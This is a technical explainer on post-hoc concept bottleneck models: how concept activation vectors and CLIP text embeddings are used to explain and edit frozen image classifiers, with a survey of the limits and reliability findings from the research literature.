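# Post-hoc concept bottlenecks: explaining and editing a frozen image classifier through concept vectors

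## What is a concept bottleneck, and why add one to a trained model?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in an image classifier whose outputs stand for named features, or concepts, that a person can recognize, such as "yellow belly" or "hooked beak". The classifier turns a photograph into a list of numbers, one per concept, and picks a class from that list alone. A person can read the list to see why the classifier chose a class, and can change the numbers or how much each one counts toward a class.

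The idea is older than deep learning. Systems from 2009 recognized faces and animals through attributes of this kind, but neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels later overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for modern networks, with a bottleneck that the network learns during training. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) showed how to add one to a network that is already trained. Its method is called PCBM, and "post-hoc concept bottleneck" covers the wider family of methods that grew from it.

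### Backbone, embedding and final layer

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) treats a deep network as a deep feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. In a network that identifies bird species from photographs, the feature extractor, or backbone, turns the pixels into a fixed-length vector called the embedding. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. The decision layer is much simpler. For each species, it multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The network predicts the species with the highest total.

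The last step is simple enough to replace easily. A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as measuring instruments and compared them to thermometers, because they don't affect the network they measure. In ResNet-50, a probe after the first block of layers misclassified 94% of validation images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, while a probe after the last block misclassified 31%. The backbone therefore makes the classes much easier for a linear classifier to separate. A linear probe on the final embedding is also the natural baseline for a concept bottleneck, since it uses the same embedding with no concepts in between.

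A linear layer with 1,000 classes and 2,048 numbers per embedding has about two million weights, which makes it hard to read. Wong and colleagues therefore trained sparse linear layers, in which a penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. About 20 of the 2,048 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier, and the sparse layer they selected scored 72.2%, against 74.0% for the dense one. To test whether people could follow the result, they showed annotators pictures illustrating five features that the layer used for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. Annotators were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where chance was 33%.

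The surviving features still have no names. A birder may see from a sparse layer that feature 1,307 counts heavily toward "goldfinch", but then has to work out what it responds to from synthetic images and highlighted regions. A concept bottleneck replaces these features with named ones.

### Why anyone would want to look inside

A classifier can be accurate because it relies on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network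 reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on its worst subgroup. This worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of how badly a spurious correlation hurts a model.

The same thing happens outside constructed datasets. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (Maron, Hekler and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that ink markings on the skin raised the melanoma scores networks gave to harmless moles. In the paper's own tests, one set of classifiers correctly cleared only 30.9% of the harmless moles in a collection where most photographs had black corners. After the researchers cropped the corners away, the figure rose to 65.8%, while melanoma detection barely changed. The corners are the likely cause, but this is not proven, because cropping also changes resolution and can cut off part of the lesion. Larger models also have this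 problem. The best vision-language model scored 37.9% on a benchmark of such errors in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025).

If the final layer of a bird classifier took named concepts as its inputs, someone could see a large weight from "water" to "waterbird" and delete it. Much of the interest in concept bottlenecks comes from the hope that people can inspect and edit a model this way.

### The original concept bottleneck model

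Koh and colleagues split the classifier into a function g, which maps an image x to a vector of predicted concepts, and a function f, which maps those concepts to a label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. To turn an ordinary network into such a model, they resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept and added a training penalty for wrong concept predictions. Every training image therefore needed concept labels as well as a class label, but at test time the model takes only the image as input.

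They tested the design on two tasks. The first was predicting the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, using 36,369 observations and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was identifying bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing color and beak shape.

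The design allows what Koh and colleagues call test-time intervention. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an image artifact for a bone spur can overwrite that concept value, and the severity prediction updates. In a simulation that used concept values already on record, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The benefit depended on how well the concept layer matched the real concepts. In a version trained with too little emphasis on concept labels, substituting the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse.

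Koh and colleagues also tested the design against a spurious correlation. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. They attribute the difference to many species sharing a concept like "black wing", which therefore appears against many backgrounds in training, making the network less likely to associate it with any one of them. They did not expect the benefit to hold for an arbitrary set of concepts.

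### Three limits

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect. CUB came with 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels. They were also noisy, since each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and then dropped rare attributes, which left 112. Few datasets outside research have comparable labels. On CUB, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the original design needed about 20 times as many concept annotations as their post-hoc design to reach similar accuracy.

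A bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. It did not do so on the x-rays, where two of the three training schemes did slightly better than the standard model. On the birds, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of test images, while a bottleneck misclassified 19.9% when its two stages were trained together and 24.0% when they were trained separately. If the concept list leaves out something the task needs, there is no obvious way to recover the lost accuracy and keep the model interpretable.

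The last limit is that overwriting a concept, such as "bone spur" for one patient, corrects one prediction without changing the model. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that if the model has learned a shortcut, it makes the same error on the next x-ray. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted a global edit, a single change to the model that would affect its behavior on every later image.

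### How CLIP puts images and words in one space

One way to avoid the labeling work is to use CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. The researchers trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. In each training step, they took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine similarity between every image and every text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raised the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowered that of the roughly one billion false ones. A photograph of a goldfinch and the words "a photo of a goldfinch" therefore get vectors that point in similar directions,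 so a person can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, without using any of that benchmark's 1.28 million training examples. This helps in building a concept bottleneck because the text encoder can turn a word such as "stripes" into a vector that is directly comparable with image embeddings.

### The post-hoc version in four steps

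Adding a concept bottleneck to the trained bird classifier goes as follows.

1. Freeze the backbone. Its weights stay as they are from here on. It can be the image encoder of CLIP, or an ordinary classifier with its final layer removed.
2. Build a concept bank. Someone chooses a list of concepts and obtains one vector in embedding space for each. The vector can come from example images with and without the concept, in which case it is a concept activation vector (CAV), or from a text encoder like CLIP's. The example images need not belong to the bird dataset, so nobody has to label the training photographs with concepts.
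3. Score each embedding. For every concept, compute a number that measures how strongly the embedding points along that concept's vector. With 112 concepts, a photograph becomes 112 concept scores.
4. Train a readable classifier on the scores, using the ordinary class labels. This is usually a sparse linear layer, and each of its coefficients is a concept weight, which links one concept to one class.

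*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished model as a chain of three functions, h(π(f(x))), where f is the frozen backbone, π turns the embedding into concept scores, and h is the classifier on top. (Koh and colleagues use f for the last stage.) Training does not change f, so it takes little compute.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied these steps to a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, using a bank of only eight dermatological concepts. The concepts with the largest weights toward "malignant" were blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, all signs that dermatologists look for. They also proposed a hybrid, PCBM-h, for when the concept bank is too limited for the task. It adds a second predictor that uses the embedding directly, so part of the prediction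 bypasses the concepts.

### What this adds to probing

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) to look for concepts in a trained network. For a network that recognizes zebras, the method finds the direction in one layer that corresponds to "striped" and computes, for each zebra image, whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. The share of images where it would shows how much stripes matter to the class. The method leaves the network unchanged, which is convenient for analysis but gives users nothing to edit. As Koh and colleagues objected, even a probe that detects a concept well does not show how to change the network's internal state for that concept alone.

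A post-hoc concept bottleneck without the hybrid part computes its prediction from the concept scores alone. If a photograph scores 0.8 on "water" and the weight from "water" to "waterbird" is 1.5, the concept adds 1.2 to the total for "waterbird". Setting the weight to zero, which is called pruning, removes the concept's contribution to that total for every image.

The concept weights belong to the new classifier, which replaces the original decision layer. That layer may have used the embedding quite differently, so sensible-looking concept weights do not show that the old model was sensible.

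Whether the new classifier deserves more trust depends on whether its concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, and whether edits to those concepts work. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to look for bird concepts in a standard network, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for a network trained on those labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random vectors can support a competitive classifier, so high accuracy on the final task does not show that the concept scores are meaningful. Pruning the concept "water" deletes one term from a sum, but Enouen and Galhotra warn that the remaining concepts may still carry part of the same information.

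## How are concept vectors learned from labeled images?

A backbone trained without labels for "stripes" may still place striped and plain images in different parts of its embedding space. The concept activation vector (CAV) for "stripes" estimates the direction from the plain images to the striped ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues find it using Kim and colleagues' procedure, which needs only a few dozen example images per concept and a linear classifier.

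### From example images to a vector

Finding the CAV for "stripes" takes four steps.

1. Collect positive images, which show stripes, and negative images, which do not.
2. Pass all of them through the frozen backbone and keep their embeddings.
3. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the two groups. This classifier draws a flat boundary between them and makes the gap on either side as wide as it can.
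4. Keep the vector that is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the positive images. This is the CAV.

In symbols, let a₁, …, aₙ be the embeddings, with tᵢ = +1 for a positive image and tᵢ = −1 for a negative one. The boundary consists of the points where w · a + b = 0, and training chooses w and b to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is zero when every image is on the correct side of the boundary and outside the gap, and it grows as images move into the gap or farther onto the wrong side. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the second term widens it by keeping w short. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The CAV is w, and b only sets the boundary's position along that direction.

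Suppose each embedding has two numbers and there are four example images. The dark plain image lies at (0, 0) and the bright plain one at (0, 4). The dark striped image lies at (2, 0) and the bright striped one at (2, 4). With a small λ, the SVM puts its boundary halfway between the plain and striped images, where the first number equals 1. This gives w = (1, 0) and b = −1, so w · a + b is −1 for both plain images and +1 for both striped ones. The CAV for "stripes" is (1, 0), so the second number, which depends only on brightness, has no effect.

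### The labeled concept banks

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 positive and 50 negative images for every concept and built three concept banks this way.

| Source of the concept images | Concepts | Examples | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broden, a collection of images labeled with visual concepts | 170 | dog, snow, stripes, blurriness | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes); COCO-Stuff (20 kinds of object in everyday scenes) |
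| CUB | 112 | wing shape, back pattern, eye color | bird species in CUB |
| Derm7pt, a set of skin images labeled with clinical signs | 8 | blue-whitish veil, pigment network, regression structures | benign or malignant lesions in two other skin datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC |

The researchers learned the bird concepts from the task's own training data and the concepts for every other task from a separate dataset. The whole dermatology bank used only 800 labels (8 concepts with 100 images each), but a vector learned on one kind of image may not track the same concept on another.

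A CAV works only with the backbone it was fitted on, because each backbone has its own embedding space. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP's ResNet-50 for the everyday photographs, a ResNet-18 trained on CUB for the birds, and an Inception network trained on HAM10000 for the lesions. Anyone who changes the backbone can reuse the example images but has to fit the vectors again.

### Other ways to find the direction

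Logistic regression also fits a vector w and a constant b, but it models the probability that an image shows the concept as σ(w · a + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The concept vector is again w.

A simpler method needs no training at all. It averages the embeddings of the positive images, averages those of the negative images and subtracts:

v = mean(positives) − mean(negatives)

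*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes a concept vector that points from the mean of all the images to the mean of the positive ones. This is the same direction as starting from the mean of the negative images. Computing the vector this way was on average 46 times faster than training an SVM.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reached the same vector by a different route. An SVM or a logistic regression predicts the concept label from the embedding. They turned this around and predicted each number in the embedding from the concept label, which gives

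h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, h is exactly the difference between the mean embeddings of images with and without the concept. This vector is called a pattern-based CAV, and the weights of a classifier are called a filter-based CAV. A pattern describes how the embedding changes when the concept appears, while a filter is used to detect the concept, so the two can point in different directions.

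The two directions coincide under certain conditions. Fisher's linear discriminant uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two group means and Σ describes how embeddings vary among images of the same group. If this variation is equal in every direction, Fisher's direction is the same as the difference of means. An SVM gives the same direction as Fisher's method applied only to its support vectors, which are the images on the edge of the gap or beyond it. When Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted SVMs to embeddings from the last layer of a ResNet-50 before its classifier, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones were support vectors, so the SVMs used nearly all of the data.

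Schmalwasser and colleagues expect the equal-variation condition to fail in practice. They compared the methods on eight large image networks, using 60 images per concept from Broden and 60 random photographs. For the seven networks on which the SVM finished in reasonable time, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90. The two methods were also similarly accurate at telling new concept images from new random ones. In 2.8% of cases, however, their accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points, and the difference of means was more accurate in most of these. But in one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM was 95% accurate, while the difference of means was 55% accurate, only slightly better than guessing.

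### Why a good boundary can point away from the concept

In the two-number example, brightness changed only the second number. Suppose instead that it raises both numbers equally. The plain images now lie at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the striped ones at (2, 0) and (6, 4). Stripes still add (2, 0) to an embedding, so the true concept direction has not changed.

The difference of means is (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0), which is exactly the stripes step. The SVM now gives w = (1, −1), which is 45 degrees off. It still separates the images perfectly, with w · a + b equal to −1 for both plain images and +1 for both striped ones. This works because the first number now mixes stripes and brightness, and subtracting the second number cancels the brightness. But (1, −1) is also the stripes step (2, 0) minus a brightness step of (1, 1), so moving an embedding along this vector makes it resemble that of a more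 striped and darker image.

By contrast, the difference of means describes the concept correctly but is the worse detector. Along its direction, (1, 0), the bright plain image scores 4 and the dark striped image scores 2, so no threshold separates striped images from plain ones.

Pahde and colleagues call anything in the embedding that is unrelated to the concept, such as brightness here, a distractor. To test whether distractors matter in real networks, they used concepts whose true direction they could compute, adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening x-rays of children's hands and swapping body parts on computer-generated birds. For each image, they took the true direction to be the change in the embedding between the versions without and with the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, the difference of means was closer to the true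 direction than the SVM vector was. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the toy example would suggest.

The scale of the numbers is a second source of error. If one number in every embedding is multiplied by 1,000, the concept's effect on that number is too. An unpenalized logistic regression then fits a weight 1,000 times smaller for that number, which leaves its predictions unchanged. As a result, the fitted vector gives very little weight to the number that the concept changes most. Rescaling the embeddings before the fit reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step. Even with rescaling, the difference of means stayed closer to the true direction in their tests.

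The choice of vector can matter a lot when editing a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained their lesion classifiers with a penalty for relying on the timestamp direction, then measured how much of each prediction came from the part of the image with the timestamp. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 55% with the SVM vector and to 26% with the difference of means. In the two other networks they tried, neither vector changed the share by more than three percentage points.

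A post-hoc concept bottleneck uses the vectors differently, to compute scores that show whether a concept is present. Pahde and colleagues therefore suggest that SVM vectors may suit it better, because the classifier on top can compensate for a tilted direction. They infer this from how the method works and did not test it. However, an SVM learns to cancel only the distractors that vary among its example images. If every image in the "stripes" set and its negative set were equally bright, the SVM would not learn to cancel brightness, and the scores could be wrong on a task where brightness varies.

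### How much the vector depends on the negative images

Kim and colleagues warned that any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if the "concept" images are chosen at random. Part of the reason is that with 100 images and 2,048 numbers per embedding, a flat boundary can almost always split the images perfectly, however arbitrary the grouping. A perfect fit to the example images is therefore no evidence that the backbone represents the concept. Kim and colleagues refit each vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random negatives and kept a result only if it was consistent across these runs. A simpler check is to measure accuracy on images left out of the fit.

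Schmalwasser and colleagues computed each concept's vector with 30 different sets of negatives, changing only the random negatives each time, and compared the results. SVM vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network, while difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.60 to 0.83. In a smaller comparison, logistic regression vectors averaged 0.59 to 0.70. Two SVM vectors for "stripes" differed more from each other than an SVM vector typically differed from the difference of means. Yet the SVM vectors classified new images with 81% to 93% accuracy on average, so many different directions can detect a concept about equally well.

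These tests used layers whose outputs had more than 100,000 numbers on average, which gives an SVM far more ways to separate the images than an embedding of 2,048 numbers does. The vectors in a PCBM may therefore be more stable, but 50 images with the concept and 50 without still do not determine a single boundary.

More negatives help. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when the concept images stay fixed and the number of random negatives, N, grows. For logistic regression they proved that

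√N (β_N − β_∞) → 𝒩(0, Σ)

where β_N is the vector fitted with N negatives and β_∞ is the vector it settles on. The right-hand side is a normal distribution with mean zero, and its covariance Σ does not depend on N. The proof assumes that the vector does settle as N grows. It follows that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly as 1/N. They proved similar results for SVMs and the difference of means, and their experiments on images, text and tables agreed. Going from 50 to 5,000 negatives should cut the variance about a hundredfold and the typical error tenfold. Random images cost almost nothing, so this is a cheap improvement.

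Adding negatives brings the vector closer to the limit set by a given image collection, but it does not correct a poor choice of images. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept can point in very different directions when they come from different collections.

The choice of negative images also affects what the vector represents. A vector that separates stripes from random photographs may partly represent any texture that fills the frame. Kim and colleagues used dotted and meshed textures as negatives to get a vector that distinguishes stripes from other patterns.

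In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to recognize melanoma. They fitted CAVs for clinical signs with 70 images per concept from Derm7pt, the same source that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used. With random images as negatives, these CAVs classified only 50% to 65% of new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% when the negatives were images that dermatologists had labeled as lacking the sign. CAVs for photographic artifacts (dark corners, dark borders and rulers) reached 80% to 90%.

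The better negatives also made the vector for regular blood vessels more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, although the two signs have opposite meanings. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that sharing a negative set made both vectors partly represent the presence of visible vessels. They concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support a meaningful explanation of the network.

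This result shows that expert labels and sensible concept names are not enough to ensure good concept vectors. The eight dermatology vectors of Yuksekgonul and colleagues may not be equally poor, since they came from a different backbone and different samples of images. The obvious measure to ask for is each concept's accuracy on new images. Nicolson and colleagues also list the PCBM paper among those that could have benefited from their checks.

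### Concepts that occur together

If two properties always appear together in the example images, no method can tell them apart. If the two-number example had only a dark plain image at (0, 0) and a bright striped image at (6, 4), the SVM and the difference of means would both point along (6, 4), which is one stripes step of (2, 0) plus four brightness steps of (1, 1). A bright plain image would score higher on this "stripes" vector than a dark striped one.

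Kim and colleagues, for example, learned a vector for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because the executives in the photographs wore suits and ties.

The same thing can happen inside the backbone when its training data links two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues tested this by training one network on each of three versions of Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple colored and textured shapes. In the first, every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, and the two vectors were slightly similar. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept.

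Entanglement can make a concept seem important when it is not. For the network trained on the second version, Kim and colleagues' test indicated that red contributed to the class "striped triangle". But this class did not depend on color, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so the network is unlikely to have relied on red. The apparent influence came from the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors.

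Overlap can also be negative. An object in Elements has only one color, and the vector for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A low score on "red" could therefore reflect the presence of blue as well as the absence of red. In a concept bank with 170 entries, some overlap of both kinds seems unavoidable, since dogs usually have fur and snow is usually white. Comparing every pair of vectors by cosine similarity takes little computation and shows which concepts a reader should not interpret separately.

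### Differences between layers

Kim and colleagues designed CAVs for use at any layer of a network, but a concept's apparent effect on a class can depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer of their Elements network, but the vector for "cross" appeared to favor a class in one layer and count against it in the next. In a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while earlier layers showed no such effect. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, at 5.5% of concept and class pairs for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet.

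A post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids the contradiction because it takes all its concept vectors from the final embedding. It is therefore limited to concepts that the final embedding still represents. Schmalwasser and colleagues followed texture concepts through a ResNet-50 during training and ranked them by how early and how well a CAV could detect them. "Wave" ranked first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Early and middle layers generally represented textures better than late ones. If a task depends on a fine texture that the final layer no longer represents, collecting more example images will not help the bottleneck detect it.

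### How probes compare with trained bottlenecks

Training an ordinary network does not ensure that each concept ends up along a single direction. This can make concepts harder to recover with a linear probe. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes predicted concepts less accurately than trained bottlenecks did, for both the knee x-rays and the birds.

| | Probe on a standard network | Trained bottleneck |
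| --- | --- | --- |
| Knee x-rays: typical concept error (lower is better) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knee x-rays: correlation with the true concept values | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Birds: share of concept labels wrong | 9% | 3% |
| Birds: F1 score (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The x-ray errors are in standard deviations, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. For the birds, the F1 score is more informative than the share of wrong labels because it combines the share of predicted concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the model predicts. Only about one bird label in ten was positive, so a model that always predicted "absent" would get about 10% of labels wrong, hardly worse than the probe. But that model's F1 score would be zero, so the probe's F1 score shows that it did find many of the concepts.

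Koh and colleagues concluded that if people know in advance which concepts matter, training the network on them is better than hoping to recover them afterward. Their comparison was fairly favorable to probes, which were trained and tested on the same datasets. For the x-rays, they also tried several layers and reported the best one. The Broden and Derm7pt vectors had neither advantage, since they were learned from a single layer, using 100 images per concept from other datasets.

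## How can words replace labeled images as the source of concept vectors?

At 100 example images per concept, a bank of 500 concepts needs 50,000 labeled images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a second way to build one. They write the concept as a word or short phrase, pass it through CLIP's text encoder and use the output as the concept vector:

c = f_text("stripes")

This requires no example images or fitting. The same phrase always gives the same vector, so the choice of negative images no longer matters. Because CLIP learned from captioned pictures, the vector for "stripes" should point toward pictures that people described with that word.

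### Why the backbone must share a space with the text encoder

Computing a concept score means multiplying each number in the image embedding by the matching number in the concept vector. An ImageNet ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers, while the text encoder for CLIP's ResNet-50 outputs 1,024, so they cannot be multiplied this way. Equal lengths would not be enough, because the 300th number in one network's embedding is unrelated to the 300th number in another's. CLIP's image and text encoders match only because they were trained together, so the text encoder from one version of CLIP does not work with the image encoder from another.

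Yuksekgonul and colleagues built text banks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and COCO-Stuff, where the backbone was CLIP's ResNet-50. They couldn't do this for the birds or the skin lesions because those backbones had no text encoder. Even in CLIP, image and text embeddings occupy somewhat separate regions of the space, which affects how best to compute the scores.

### Collecting the words from ConceptNet

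Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose the words for the bank from ConceptNet, an open graph of general knowledge in which named relations connect words and phrases. They looked up each class name and kept every phrase linked to it by any of five relations. In the table, the first three examples are theirs and the last two are illustrations.

| Relation | What it supplies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
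| hasA | features | a cat has whiskers |
| isA | broader categories | a dog is a canine |
| partOf | parts | a bumper is part of a truck |
| HasProperty | qualities | a rose is red |
| MadeOf | materials | a table is made of wood |

For the class "cat" in CIFAR-10, the procedure works as follows.

1. Look up "cat" in ConceptNet. The hasA relation gives "whiskers", "four legs" and "sharp claws", and the other four relations may add more.
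2. Do the same for the other nine classes and merge the results, which leaves 206 phrases.
3. Pass each phrase through the text encoder to get 206 concept vectors.

The merged bank doesn't record which class each phrase came from. The classifier has to learn from the training images that "whiskers" counts toward "cat", and it can also give "whiskers" a weight toward "dog". "Four legs" may help separate cats from ships, but not from horses.

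The same procedure gave 527 concepts for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff. The average is about 21 concepts per class for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 41 for the 20 classes of COCO-Stuff. Classes can share phrases, so a given class may have more than the average, but the CIFAR-100 bank is still small for a task with many similar classes.

Later methods often ask a language model for the words instead. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, reused lists that GPT-3 had generated from class names, with 892 concepts for CIFAR-100, 370 for the CUB birds and 4,751 for ImageNet. A language model can describe classes that a general knowledge graph covers poorly, such as individual bird species. But the lists can become longer than anyone is likely to read. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) note in *Explain via Any Concept* that one method,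 LaBo, needs around 10,000 concepts for a dataset of 200 classes.

### When the label gets into its own explanation

A drawback of the isA relation is that it adds "canine" to the bank for "dog", although dogs are the only canines in CIFAR-10. If the classifier then gives "canine" a large weight toward "dog", the explanation is that the picture shows a dog because it shows a canine. This is true but circular, and the user doesn't learn which visible features mattered.

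Such words can also make the bottleneck look better than it is. If the bank contains a near-synonym of every class, the new classifier can do almost what CLIP already does with the class names, so it can be accurate without using features such as whiskers or legs.

How serious this is depends on the task. In CIFAR-10, "animal" is less of a problem than "canine" because six of the ten classes are animals. In a task that separates dog breeds, "canine" would apply to every class and would not help tell them apart. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not describe a step for removing near-synonyms of class names. A filter could drop any phrase whose text embedding is very similar to that of a class name, but the threshold is hard to choose because a good concept such as "whiskers" is also closely associated with "cat". Checking the bank by hand is practical with 206 phrases but much less so with 4,751.

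### Reaching a backbone that has no text encoder

An ordinary image network can still use text concepts if its embeddings can be translated into CLIP's space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) found in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* that a linear map plus a constant is often enough. They passed the ImageNet training images through both networks and chose a matrix W and a vector b to minimize the average of

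‖Wᵀa + b − z‖²

where a is the backbone's embedding of an image and z is CLIP's embedding of the same image. This step needs images but no labels, and one map serves for any number of concepts. If t is the text vector for "stripes", its dot product with the translated embedding is

t · (Wᵀa + b) = (Wt) · a + t · b

The last term is the same for every image, so Wt is a concept vector in the backbone's space, like a CAV except that it came from a word.

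Moayeri and colleagues tested this on RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset whose images have labels for 28 attributes. They translated the embeddings of an ImageNet ResNet-50, scored them against the 28 attribute names and trained a linear classifier on the scores. It reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier that used the true attribute labels. They also checked the scores against those labels. The average AUROC was 0.8, meaning an image with the attribute outscored an image without it about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. The map cannot recover features that the backbone did not learn. In their tests with text vectors, most ImageNet networks classified handwritten digits only slightly better than chance, although most of them beat the CLIP model that supplied the vectors at classifying colors.

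Tan and colleagues instead train the backbone itself to match CLIP's space. For each class, they average CLIP's embeddings of the training images and pull the backbone's embeddings toward that average while the backbone learns the task. They use the average rather than each image's own CLIP embedding because CLIP may place some images among those of another class. Users can choose new text concepts after training, but the backbone is no longer frozen, so the method does not explain or convert an existing network.

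### Where words give poor vectors

CLIP learned from captions on the internet, so it best represents concepts that such captions mention. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected it to represent "red" and "thorns" well but to be less reliable for specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a hazy bluish area that can be a sign of melanoma. CLIP can also miss fine distinctions between everyday objects. In tests by Ozdemir and colleagues, CLIP's ResNet-50 matched images of birds to the right one of 200 species names only about 47% of the time. A model that confuses the names of similar birds may also fail to represent the small differences in beak or wing that distinguish them.

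A text encoder also returns a vector for any phrase, including one that names nothing visible. If "loyal" is in the bank for "dog", its vector may well point toward pictures of dogs, because people use the word about dogs. The classifier can then use "loyal" as another near-synonym for the class. Even a phrase for a visible feature, such as "sharp claws", could score highly on a photograph of a sleeping cat that shows no claws, because the phrase is associated with cats. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP's scores depend on the presence of a part or on its context, and reported a significant risk of "concept hallucination".

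One response is to use an object detector to determine which concepts are present. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) get concepts from a language model and give the phrases to OWLv2, a detector that accepts text. A concept counts as present only if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence, and they train the concept layer on these yes-or-no labels. Collecting the words still takes no manual work, but each label now depends on what the detector finds at a particular place in the image. The detector can also make mistakes, and running it on every training image takes more computation than encoding a list of phrases.

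A concept's vector also depends on how the concept is worded. ConceptNet lists "roof" as a part of a truck, but the text encoder receives only the word "roof", which also applies to houses. Moayeri and colleagues reduced the effect of any single wording by placing each concept in several templates, such as "a photo of {}", and averaging the resulting vectors. For a context such as "in a tree", they could also insert each class name in turn and average over those vectors.

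Longer phrases are not always better. When Moayeri and colleagues searched for images using several conditions in one phrase, CLIP's text encoder gave some words too much influence and often ignored negations. They got better results by encoding each condition separately and requiring a low score for anything they wanted to exclude. This could be a problem in dermatology, where "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" point toward opposite diagnoses. If the encoder gives the two phrases nearly the same vector, the bottleneck cannot separate them. A quick comparison of the two text vectors before training would show whether they are too similar.

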